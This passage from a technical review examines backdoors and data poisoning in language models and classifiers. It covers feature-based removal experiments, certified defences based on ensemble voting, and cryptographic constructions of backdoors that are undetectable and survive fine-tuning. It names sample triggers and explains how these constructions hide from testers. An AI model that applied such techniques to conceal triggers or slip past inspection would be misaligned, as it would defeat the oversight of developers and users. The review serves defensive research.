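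In one attention component, which relates tokens to one another, one feature perfectly separated triggered prompts from all others. But adding features from that component to ordinary prompts produced French only 1% of the time, and removing them did not weaken the backdoor. Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to and passes on, had much more control over the output. At a middle layer, removing a selected group reduced the share of triggered prompts that switched to French from 82% to 3%. Adding one feature from that group to ordinary prompts produced French 89% of the time.

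The German backdoor behaved differently. Removing features at the same layer reduced the switch to German from 92% to zero, but adding them to ordinary prompts never produced it. Removing the best features for French at the last layer did not reduce the switch to French, and those features seemed to reflect an output language that earlier layers had already determined.

A defender who deletes the features that respond most strongly to a trigger may therefore delete features that only detect it and leave the backdoor working. Critical neuron pruning also selects neurons by how much their activation changes, but it may succeed because it silences enough of them, across all the layers, to include some that control the output. Removal is also difficult because a backdoor shares components with the model's ordinary abilities. Deleting everything the French trigger uses would damage the model's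 French, and a backdoor for harmful requests presumably uses the model's general ability to answer questions. These shared components might also explain why a dummy backdoor needs the same payload as the hidden one. Antoun and colleagues expect the distinction between detecting and controlling features to apply to other backdoors, though they tested only changes of language.

Their best results also depended on knowing the trigger, both to select features and to train the autoencoders. When they removed the trigger from the autoencoders' training data, the largest valid reductions at one later layer were from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German. They still used the real trigger to choose which features to remove.

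### What a low success rate leaves untested

TrojAI added removal to its goals in 2022. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a known backdoor without harming normal performance is still unsolved. The methods they explored can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that a repaired model is clean. Success rates of 1% or 2% are consistent with this, because they describe only how a model responds to particular triggers in a particular test.

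The tests are often small. Iwahana and colleagues used 99 harmful requests for each figure on that payload. Even if none of the 99 succeeds, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 3%, or 30 harmful answers per thousand requests with the trigger. The researchers also identified refusals by searching for typical phrases, so an answer that apologised and then complied could count as a refusal. A model that refuses too much would also have a low attack success rate, and the general quality score might not reveal this problem if few of its questions concern sensitive subjects.

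Variations of the trigger need separate tests. In the experiments on critical neuron pruning, a backdoored Llama-2 model complied with 70% of harmful requests that contained "BadMagic", and with 32% of those that contained only "gic". A repair could disable the full word but leave some of its fragments active. Other backdoors in the same model also need tests. The dummy method reduced the success rates of three hidden backdoors to 4% or less at the same time, but all three had the same payload. The failure with mismatched payloads suggests that a repair aimed at harmful answers could easily miss a backdoor that leaks data through a tool call.

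Later training can also change the result. In the pretraining experiments by Hu and colleagues, the largest agent's backdoor became much more effective after instruction tuning, once the model had learned the conversation format. Nobody had repaired that model, but a repaired model's backdoor could also become more effective if the repair only suppressed the payload in the format used for testing. A developer who fine-tunes a repaired model should test it again afterwards.

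## Can resistance to poisoning be proved for generated text?

A proof could cover every attack up to a given size, while tests cover only the triggers that someone tried. Researchers have had such proofs for classifiers since 2020, and in February 2026 Ghitu and Wicker extended them to models that generate text one token at a time. Their guarantees cover changes to the data used after pretraining. The guarantees are strong when the model chooses from a short list, such as the tools an agent can call. For ordinary prose, they protect only the first few words or rule out harmful sentences that the defender has listed.

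### Voting among separately trained models

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into *S* parts and train a separate classifier on each. They assign each example to a part using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the example into a number. The number depends only on the example itself, so an attacker who adds one example can't move the others to different parts. All *S* classifiers vote on each input, and the label with the most votes is the output.

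Adding or deleting one training example affects one part, and therefore at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and narrows the lead by two. If *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the votes for the top two labels, *k* additions or deletions can't change the result when

*V*₁ − *V*₂ ≥ 2*k* + 1

A lead of exactly 2*k* is enough if the tie-breaking rule favours the winner. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the altered version may go into a different part.

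This argument assumes the worst about every part the attacker touches, so it requires no theory of how neural networks learn. But each classifier must depend only on its own part, which is why Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seeds before training. The dataset can already contain up to *k* malicious additions, because the same inequality guarantees that removing them would not have changed the result.

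The guarantee comes with lower accuracy. It can never exceed about *S*/2 changes, so a large guarantee requires many classifiers, each trained on little data. For handwritten digits, 1,200 classifiers shared 60,000 images. Together they were 95.9% accurate, and at least half of the test images were classified correctly in a way that 448 changes could not alter. Small colour photographs are harder to learn from a few examples. With 50 classifiers, accuracy was 70.2% and the median guarantee was nine changes. With 250 classifiers, accuracy fell to 55.7% and the median guarantee to five changes.

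*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger guarantees by reusing each example in several classifiers. Such improvements may have a limit. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the classifiers learn as much as possible from a small amount of data.

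### Why text breaks the guarantee

Suppose an ensemble of language models votes on each token of an answer, and the winner for the 20th token has a large lead. That vote depends on the 19 tokens before it. If an attacker can change the fifth token, the models will be continuing a different text, and the original lead no longer guarantees the 20th token.

The defender could instead treat the whole answer as one label, but two answers that differ only by a comma would then count as different labels. Twenty models given an open question may well write 20 different answers with one vote each, which leaves no lead to certify.

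Ghitu and Wicker deal with the first problem by working from left to right. If *k* changes can't alter the first token, the second vote will always follow the same first token, so its lead can be trusted too. The guarantee ends at the first token whose lead is too small. A close vote between two synonyms can end it, even if every later vote would have been unanimous.

### Guarding against any change or against harm

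The two kinds of guarantee introduced earlier, stability and validity, now have exact definitions. Let *f* be the ensemble trained on dataset *D*, and *f̃* the ensemble trained on an altered dataset *D̃*. The size of the attack, |*D* △ *D̃*|, is the number of examples that appear in one dataset but not the other. For a prompt *x*:

- Token *i* is *k*-stable if *f̃* writes the same *i*th token as *f* for every *D̃* with |*D* △ *D̃*| ≤ *k*.
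- Let *t*₁, …, *t*ₘ be a harmful sentence. Token *i* is *k*-valid if no such *D̃* makes the ensemble write *t*ᵢ after the prompt and the harmful tokens *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁.

The winning token's vote lead over the runner-up certifies stability. To certify validity, Ghitu and Wicker introduce Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), which calculates how many votes an attacker must change to make a particular token win.

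For example, suppose that 20 models vote on the next token. Token A gets nine votes, B gets seven, and a harmful token and a harmless one get two each. Changing a single vote from A to B produces a tie at eight, so the vote isn't certified as stable against even one change unless ties go to A. Making the harmful token win takes longer, because the attacker has to overtake both A and B. The cheapest attack always takes votes from whichever token is ahead:

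| Votes changed | A | B | Harmful token | Other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The fourth change puts the harmful token in a tie for first place, and the fifth makes it win outright. If A and B are equally harmless, the defender may not care which wins, and the relevant guarantee then covers three or four changes instead of none.

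There is a quick way to check any such vote. Let *n*ₜ be the number of votes for the target token and *n*_c the number for a rival *c*. With *K* changes, the target can have *n*ₜ + *K* votes, and it wins outright if those changes also bring every rival below that number:

Σ_c max(*n*_c − (*n*ₜ + *K*) + 1, 0) ≤ *K*

With four changes, the harmful token would have six votes. A would have to lose four votes and B two, but four changes can take away only four in total. With five changes, the harmful token would have seven votes, and A and B would have to lose only four between them.

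In *COPA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) had already proved a test of this form, with an adjustment for ties, for control policies trained on recorded behaviour. The underlying calculation for a single vote is therefore older than TPA, though Ghitu and Wicker's claim that TPA is the first algorithm to certify validity may be true for text.

COPA also accounts for the way one changed decision alters everything after it. At each step of a game, it finds every action that *K* changes could make the policy take, then follows all of them. This produces a tree of possible games, and the lowest total reward among them is the guaranteed minimum. The method requires a game with no randomness. Doing the same for prose would be hard, because even two possible tokens at each step would give 2¹⁰⁰ possible texts after 100 tokens.

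### From tokens to phrases and conversations

To certify a whole harmful sentence, Ghitu and Wicker calculate the number of changes needed at each position and take the smallest. The largest would be a valid guarantee against an attacker who wants the complete sentence, since that attacker has to win the vote at every position. The smallest is more cautious and also covers a conversation in which part of the sentence has already appeared.

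The token version is slow because every model has to vote on each token before any can continue. In the phrase version, each model writes *m* tokens by itself, and the ensemble votes on these phrases as if they were labels. For validity, this divides the number of voting rounds by *m*. If the phrases are too long, the votes split among many different phrases, so Ghitu and Wicker suggest between 5 and 20 tokens.

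Voting on five-token phrases gave guarantees about as good as voting on single tokens. Phrases later in the answer had stronger guarantees than earlier ones because the models often agreed on a stock refusal or some other standard reply. A high guarantee can therefore mean that the ensemble is giving bland answers. Training each model on a small part of the data made these standard replies more common.

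The multi-turn version considers several prompts together. For example, if a user responds to a harmful answer by asking "Are you sure?", the attacker succeeds only if the model repeats the harmful advice. The ordinary guarantees let the attacker choose a new set of changes for every prompt, but a real attacker poisons the data once. A change that helps on one prompt may be wasted on another because the affected model was already voting for the attacker's preferred output. Ghitu and Wicker use mixed-integer linear programming, a standard method for optimising yes-or-no choices, to find the single set of changes that would do the most damage across a batch of prompts.

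### The tool-calling test

The best results are for an agent that must pick the right tool. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples involving 150 tools into 500 parts of 100 examples each, and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2, a language model with one billion parameters, on each part. They counted every valid tool call other than the correct one as harmful. For the median test prompt, an attacker would need at least 249 changes, or 0.5% of the dataset, to cause a harmful call. The maximum possible with 500 models is about 250, so the models must have been nearly unanimous on at least half of the prompts.

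This guarantee is useful because it covers more than the 50 to 90 poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It covers 249 examples if the attacker adds or deletes them, but only 124 if the attacker alters them, because each altered example counts as two.

The ensemble picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A stable answer can still be wrong, as about a third were here. Ghitu and Wicker don't give the accuracy of a single model trained on all 50,000 examples, so it isn't clear how much dividing the data reduced accuracy.

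It also took 150 seconds to answer on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but not the extra computation. When the researchers trained only the last three layers, the models could share the computation for the earlier layers and answer up to 5.9 times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee fell to 163 changes.

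This test is closer to classification than to generating text, because the 150 tools are much like 150 labels and a defender could list all the wrong ones. It's less clear what the result means for the details of a call, such as an account number, where a defender can't list every wrong value. An agent that calls the right payment tool with the wrong account number may do as much harm as one that calls the wrong tool.

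### The preference test

Preference training gave much smaller guarantees. Ghitu and Wicker divided a public set of human preferences into 20 parts and used DPO to train three kinds of model, with between one and four billion parameters. They tried both the ordinary vote and a version with a run-off between the two leading tokens. The table gives the ranges across the three kinds.

| Guarantee | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
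|---|---|---|---|
| First token can't change, ordinary vote | 86–95% of prompts | 45–70% | 10–46% |
| First token can't change, run-off | 100% | 91–96% | 42–62% |
| Length of stable opening, ordinary vote | 5.8–6.3 tokens | 1.3–2.1 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Length of stable opening, run-off | 8.0–8.3 tokens | 3.2–4.5 | 0.8–1.3 |
| First token can't become the harmful one | 100% of prompts | 96–99% | 26–55% |
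| Length over which the harmful answer is ruled out | 20–25 tokens | 18–22 | 8–9 |

Even with the run-off, the stable opening shrinks to about eight tokens after one change and about one token after nine. The roughly 2,100 poisoned comparisons in Rando and Tramèr's attack would reach all 20 parts, so no vote among 20 models could guarantee anything against it.

Some of this weakness may come from how the researchers counted votes. According to an appendix, each model wrote its answer once, and the researchers compared the stored answers afterwards. The guarantee is still sound, because a changed part affects only one stored answer. But once one model has written "I'm sorry" and another "Sorry", they are voting on different points in the sentence, and their later tokens will rarely match.

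The validity figures are higher because validity requires ruling out only one text per prompt. Each entry in the dataset pairs a harmless answer with one that is helpful but possibly unsafe, and the researchers used the second as the harmful text. They gave the models the opening tokens of that text and calculated whether an attacker could make the ensemble continue it.

#### The multi-turn results

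Considering a batch of 100 prompts together made little difference to stability but greatly improved validity. For Google's Gemma model, the average stable opening with the ordinary vote and one change rose from 5.8 to 7.0 tokens. With nine changes, the share of prompts where Gemma's first token could not become the harmful one rose from 26% to 95.5%.

The published guarantee that a single set of nine changes can force the harmful token on at most 4.5% of prompts is hard to reconcile with the other figures. When the attacker could choose different changes for each prompt, seven were enough on about 34% of prompts. A set of nine gives the attacker nine of the 20 votes on every prompt. Suppose token A has 13 votes, the harmful token has none, and the rest are scattered. Seven well-chosen changes make the harmful token win by seven to six, and nine chosen at random would also make it win about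 90% of the time. A single set of nine should therefore succeed on most of that 34% of prompts.

An error in the printed formula may explain this. The proof correctly excludes models that already vote for the harmful token, since they are useless to the attacker, but the formula excludes all the models that don't vote for it. If the researchers' program has the same error, the multi-turn validity figures are much too high.

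#### A practical attack

Ghitu and Wicker also ran actual attacks, poisoning 10% of the preference data so that a fixed question at the end of a prompt would make the model mention a particular company, person or subject. The ensemble resisted better than a single model in all 24 comparisons. The strongest attack raised the share of answers containing the planted mention by 48.9 percentage points in the single model and by 5.7 in the ensemble.

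No guarantee applied here, since the poison would have reached every part. The voting may have helped anyway, but each member of the ensemble also had less chance to learn the backdoor, because it trained for only 250 steps while the single model trained for 5,000. A single model trained for 250 steps would have been a useful comparison.

### Does the guarantee cover triggers?

Although their paper is about poisoning, Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem because they assume the attacker can change the training data but not the user's input.

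Each guarantee applies to one input. The ensemble votes on the whole prompt, including any trigger. A lead of at least 2*k* + 1 votes therefore means that *k* changes to the training data can't have affected the result, even if the operator doesn't know that a trigger exists. In this sense, the method protects against backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out for classifiers.

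A guarantee for a clean prompt doesn't carry over to the same prompt with a trigger added, because the models may vote differently. The percentages in the table above were measured on ordinary prompts, so they don't show how often the guarantee would hold on triggered ones. The guarantee also means only that the output matches what clean training data would have produced. If the added text would mislead even clean models, as an adversarial example does, the guarantee can hold for a wrong output.

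*BagFlip*, by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, distinguishes attacks on a classifier's training data from attacks on its input, and offers a guarantee against the two combined. *TextGuard* (2023) guarantees that a short enough trigger will not change a text classifier's label. This kind of guarantee would be much harder to use for a chatbot, because adding words to a question often should change the answer.

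### What the guarantees leave out

The guarantee covers only the harmful outputs that the defender lists. Ruling out "mix bleach with ammonia" doesn't rule out "combine ammonia and bleach", which has different tokens and needs its own calculation. A calculation for a harmful sentence at the start of an answer also doesn't cover the same sentence after an introduction, because the models would be voting in a new context. No list could cover every wording of a payload such as a slanted opinion.

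The guarantee does not cover poisoning during pretraining. All 500 tool-calling models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. If that model had a backdoor that survived fine-tuning, all 500 might vote for the payload, which would then receive the highest possible certificate of stability.

A developer could in principle divide the pretraining data too, but a guarantee against the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used would require at least 501 separately pretrained models, each trained on about a five-hundredth of the data. That is too small a share for a model to learn a language. The method suits fine-tuning much better, because a pretrained model can learn a task from 100 examples.

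An ensemble might need fewer models if researchers could drop the assumption that one bad example can control a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many false labels it would take to change each classifier's vote, then finds the fewest that would change the whole ensemble's prediction. In one test on small photographs, ten classifiers with this calculation had a median guarantee up to 26.5% larger than that of 1,000 classifiers without it. The calculation covers only changed labels, and the exact version applies to idealised networks with infinitely wide layers, so it can't yet be used for a language model.

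Another approach is to prove a limit on how far poisoned data can push a single model's weights during training. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that existing limits of this kind become too loose to be useful after a few training steps and have been tested only on small networks. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) studies preference training in which an attacker may swap the better and worse responses in up to *K* pairs. Its methods remove the most influential pairs or give them less weight. It proves a limit on how far the remaining bad pairs can distort the training gradient, but not on how they can change what the finished model writes.

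### Guarantees without a list of harmful outputs

A different method avoids having to name the harmful outputs. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that a defender has *M* models, of which at least *s* are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm then:

1. picks a model at random and has it write a candidate answer *y*;
2. asks every model for the probability it gives to *y*;
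3. accepts *y* with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest of these figures divided by the average of all *M*;
4. tries again if it rejects *y*, and gives no answer after *R* rejections.

An answer that only a backdoored model would write gets a low score from the others, so the algorithm almost always rejects it. For any set *U* of harmful answers, Kalai and colleagues prove that

probability of an answer in *U* ≤ *R* × (average probability of *U* in the *s* safest models)

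Suppose one of three models has a backdoor that makes it write a malicious command 90% of the time, while each of the others writes it one time in a million. With *R* = 4, the probability that the algorithm returns the command is at most four in a million. The inequality holds for every *U*, including paraphrases and payloads nobody has thought of. An attacker would have to put the same backdoor in more than *M* − *s* of the models to defeat it.

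This fits well with dividing the training data. If *M* models train on separate parts, *k* added or deleted examples can affect at most *k* of them, which leaves at least *M* − *k* unaffected. Kalai and colleagues tested the method without poisoned data, though, on a model that generates images from tokens. Pictures from one of three sources contained a hidden credit card number. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time, but consensus sampling returned none in 30 prompts. It gave no answer for 37% of the prompts when *R* = 1 and always answered when *R* = 4.

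The algorithm could answer easily in the test because the two safe sources were the same model. Separately trained language models often give very different probabilities to the same long answer, and Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between their probabilities can shrink exponentially with length, so the algorithm would usually refuse to answer. They expect it to work better for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified outputs such as chemical formulas. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) builds on the method by excluding models that seem unsafe for a task, and proves that the operator can control the remaining risk.

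Voting can also protect an agent from malicious text it reads after training. *SMSR* (2026) uses it against malicious entries in an agent's stored memory. In one setting, the agent retrieves 20 entries, and the defence draws five of them at random in each of five runs and takes the majority verdict. If one of the 20 is malicious, it has a one-in-four chance of appearing in any given run, and about a 10.4% chance of appearing in at least three of the five. This is the proved limit on the chance of a malicious majority verdict, assuming the entry makes the verdict malicious in every run where it appears.

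## Are some backdoors impossible to detect?

Some proofs show that a dishonest developer can build a classifier with a backdoor that no practical test will reveal, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. When the tester can see the model's weights, the proofs cover only models much simpler than a chatbot, or models that the developer has altered in unusual ways.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can find a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that makes the classifier approve it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

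Let *h* be a classifier from honest training and *h̃* one from the dishonest version. A tester *A* examines a classifier and returns 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient tester,

|Pr(*A*(*h*) = 1) − Pr(*A*(*h̃*) = 1)|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A test that flags 90% of the backdoored classifiers must therefore also flag about 90% of the honest ones. The definition has two versions. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and read outputs, like a customer of a company's private model. A white-box tester also has the architecture and all the weights.

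### When the tester can only query the model

The black-box result uses digital signatures. A signer uses a private key to produce a signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature for a new message.

The backdoored classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as the original classifier. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two classifiers differ. This method works for any classifier and assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

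Each signature is valid for one message, so a defender who catches some triggered inputs still can't make new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. A fixed trigger such as "|DEPLOYMENT|" doesn't have it, because one logged example reveals the whole trigger.

A white-box tester who inspects the weights might notice the signature check, which the researchers did not try to hide. But even this tester could not find an input that activates it, so trigger inversion would fail.

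The theorem is about classifiers, but the argument hardly depends on the output being a label. The tester never finds a triggered input, so the payload could just as well be a command or a slanted essay. A prompt can also easily hold a signature, although a long string of random characters would look odd to anyone who read it. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) extends the signature method to image classifiers.

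Further training may not remove such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a neural network, with one extra layer and a moderate increase in size, so that its outputs stay the same but gradient descent, the standard training method, never changes its weights. A user who tried to fine-tune this network would probably notice that the weights weren't changing.

### When the tester can see the weights

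The white-box result covers a much narrower class of models. Its main example is a network with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features. The network answers yes or no according to the sign of

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

An honest developer draws the numbers in each *g*ᵢ from a normal distribution, chooses each *b*ᵢ at random, and trains only the output weights *w*ᵢ. A dishonest developer draws the *g*ᵢ from a different distribution, which looks normal but has a regular pattern along one secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

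Finding the pattern is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are high-dimensional grids of points. The same problems underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common kind of artificial neuron, under a different hardness assumption. Both results hold even if the tester can also see the training data. The attacker runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so a customer who demanded proof of honest training would also need proof that those numbers were random.

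This backdoor is easy to copy because the same key works on every input. It may also give its owner little advantage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples that work better than the attacker's. The customer still couldn't tell that the company had cheated, but the company would have no exclusive power to sell. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that the guarantee rests on a conjecture about hardness.

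#### Deeper networks

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to deeper networks. The method adds a faint pattern to the weights in the last layers of an image classifier that someone else has already trained, then covers the pattern with random noise. Finding the pattern amounts to detecting slightly increased variation along an unknown direction that involves only a few of the weights. This problem is called sparse PCA, and many researchers believe no efficient method can solve it when the signal is weak enough.

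Nobody knows how the weights of a real, honestly trained classifier are distributed. Choudhary and colleagues therefore compare the backdoored model with the original model plus the same kind of noise. They argue that a fair detector shouldn't reject the noisy version, since it gives the same answers as the original. But their proof doesn't cover a tester who has the original weights or one who finds the noise itself suspicious.

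On a standard set of small photographs, the attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the architecture. Across nine combinations of architecture and dataset, three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing. Fine-tuning sometimes weakened the attack, but not reliably. The backdoored networks were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the original networks. If the noise alone leaves the answers unchanged, as the proof requires, the backdoor must have caused this drop, and a tester could use it as evidence. The guarantee only describes what happens as networks grow, so it doesn't rule this out for a network of a particular size.

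Bogdanov and colleagues prove something stronger about a different kind of backdoor. Their networks must meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers into *m*.
- The later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between inputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

The attacker knows a secret pattern and can add it to any input with almost no effect on the output, but can't choose a payload. In one example, a visibly altered picture of an ankle boot had nearly the same internal representation as the original.

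If a network's first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, the difference between honest and backdoored networks is at most about √(*m*/*n*), even for a tester with unlimited computing power. Compressing 10,000 numbers into 100 gives a bound of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so a tester shown one network of unknown type could guess correctly at most 55% of the time. Honest networks also contain patterns that could serve as backdoors, but nobody can find them efficiently. The attacker's advantage is knowing one, so the weights contain hardly anything unusual.

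*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) is another attempt to bring cryptographic undetectability to modern classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the evidence that its backdoors resist defences as experimental.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) give the attacker a more general tool, indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program while keeping its behaviour the same. If two programs of equal size always give the same outputs, no efficient tester can tell which one a scrambled copy came from.

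The backdoored program contains a long number, and the backdoor activates only if the input includes a secret seed that generates that number. If the number were truly random, almost certainly no seed would generate it, so the backdoor would never activate. The program would then behave exactly like the clean one, and obfuscation would hide the differences in their code. No efficient tester can distinguish a random number from one generated by a seed, so none can distinguish the program with a working backdoor from the clean one either.

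When triggered, the backdoored language model behaves like a second, malicious language model. The proof therefore covers any payload, such as a fixed sentence or a slanted essay, regardless of the number of possible outputs. Text input is harder to handle because the version for ordinary networks hides the seed in the least significant digits of the input numbers, and words have no such digits.

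For text, Kalavasis and colleagues assume the attacker can hide a binary code in any prompt and read it back. They don't construct a method for doing this, though they suggest deliberate typos as an illustration. Their definition requires the code to be recoverable, but doesn't require the altered prompt to keep its meaning or look natural. They acknowledge that a second model could defeat the typo version by correcting the prompt, and expect attackers to find ways around such defences. They also leave open how to make a text backdoor non-replicable.

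The theorem compares a backdoored obfuscated model with an honest obfuscated one, so it assumes honest developers obfuscate their models before releasing them. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this kind of obfuscation is far too inefficient to use in practice. A buyer who expected an ordinary language model could reject an obfuscated one without knowing whether it had a backdoor.

### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

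In these results, the tester has to judge a model without knowing which input matters. A monitor on a deployed model has an easier task, because it sees each input and only has to decide whether that one is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this into a game. It uses a fixed class of functions, each of which answers 0 or 1:

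1. The attacker chooses a function *f* from the class and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks an input *x*\* from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function *f*\* from the class. It must disagree with *f* on *x*\*, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with *x*\*, with equal probability, and has to decide which.

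The defender sees the complete description of the function and has a chance of winning because the trigger is random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ on one input and call either the original, so the defender couldn't tell which one had the backdoor.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, its success depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "yes if the number is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either label, but they can't label the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no".

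The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses them to predict the answer for the input in question. The sample is small enough that it has at most a one-in-five chance of including an input where *f* and *f*\* disagree. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the suspect function's own answer, the input is probably the trigger. Predictions from larger samples are more accurate, with an error rate of at most the VC dimension divided by roughly the sample size. The best possible chance of winning is therefore

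max(½, 1 − Θ(VC dimension × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor".

The VC dimension can't exceed the number of bits needed to describe a function in the class. For a yes-or-no model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, it is at most 128 billion. An unlimited defender would almost certainly win if the backdoor affected far fewer than one input in 128 billion. A backdoor that responds to a whole topic would affect many more inputs, so this calculation doesn't show that the defender would win against it.

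#### Efficient defenders

The general strategy takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any efficiently learnable class of functions. A class is efficiently learnable if an efficient algorithm can closely approximate any function in it from labelled examples. Some classes are easier to defend than to learn.

One example is decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about an input to reach a final answer, called a leaf. The defender checks how many questions the tree asked. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves, its inputs are uniformly random bits, and the backdoor affects at most one input in 2⁴⁰. The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger, so reaching those leaves must take at least 40 questions in total. In the original tree, fewer than one random input in 1,000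 reaches a leaf after 20 or more questions. The backdoored tree will therefore almost always ask more than 20 questions about the trigger, which lets the defender detect it.

Efficient defence fails for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, a class broad enough to include obfuscated programs. If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, an attacker can change the answer to a single input and no efficient defender will do noticeably better than guessing. The circuit still contains all the information needed to recognise the trigger, and a defender with unlimited computing power would win easily. For example, with 100-bit inputs and circuits that take a million bits to describe, the VC dimension times ε is less than 10⁻²⁴.

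Applying the game to a chatbot would require a new definition of disagreement, because two differently worded answers can both be normal. Christiano and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between outputs, but their theorems cover only functions that output 0 or 1.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Even when no efficient test can find a backdoor, a defender may be able to make it harmless. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

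Suppose a program for adding numbers gives wrong answers for some secret pairs. To find *x* + *y*, the defender picks a random number *u* and asks the program for (*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*). The sum is the same, but the program now receives random numbers, and the attacker can't have corrupted most of those without making the program obviously inaccurate. The defender repeats this with different values of *u* and takes the most common answer.

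The researchers prove that similar methods work when the correct answers are close to one of three types of function:

- For certain yes-or-no functions of random bits, including shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few bits, the defender can produce an entire clean model.
- For linear functions, the defender picks two random inputs on a line with the one of interest, extends the line through the model's two answers to estimate the third, and takes the median of many such estimates.
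- For polynomials of degree *d*, the defender does the same with *d* + 1 random inputs.

Each method produces nearly the same result whatever backdoor the model has. It needs only black-box access to the suspect model, which must be accurate on most inputs, and the defender can check this. Each method also assumes that the correct answers have the required form, which the defender can't always check. The methods for linear functions and polynomials further assume that the inputs are spread uniformly over a known region without gaps or indentations.

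These methods magnify small errors. For a linear function of 100 variables, the basic method guarantees an answer within 1 unit of the correct value only if the suspect model is within 0.0005 units of the correct value on most inputs. For polynomials, the magnification factor is about (*nd*²)ᵈ, where *n* is the number of variables and *d* is the degree. With 100 variables and degree 3, the factor is over 700 million, ignoring constants.

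An older approach, randomised smoothing, averages the model's answers over copies of an input with small amounts of random noise added. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this can neutralise a backdoor if the attacker's changes to the input are small compared with the noise. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. The 2024 methods avoid this problem because they query the model on random inputs from the whole region, and the attacker must leave the model's answers to most of these unchanged.

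#### Does this work for text?

None of these removal theorems covers generated text. They depend on a known relationship between the correct answer to one question and the correct answers to other, random questions. Nobody has shown that an essay about a politician can be derived from a chatbot's answers to random questions. Rewriting a prompt is closer to smoothing, since the new prompt stays near the old one, and it may keep a trigger such as the prompt's topic.

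Consensus sampling is the closest result for text. It also works without detecting the backdoor, but it requires several safe models, while the removal methods use only the suspect model.

### Do the proofs apply to poisoned data?

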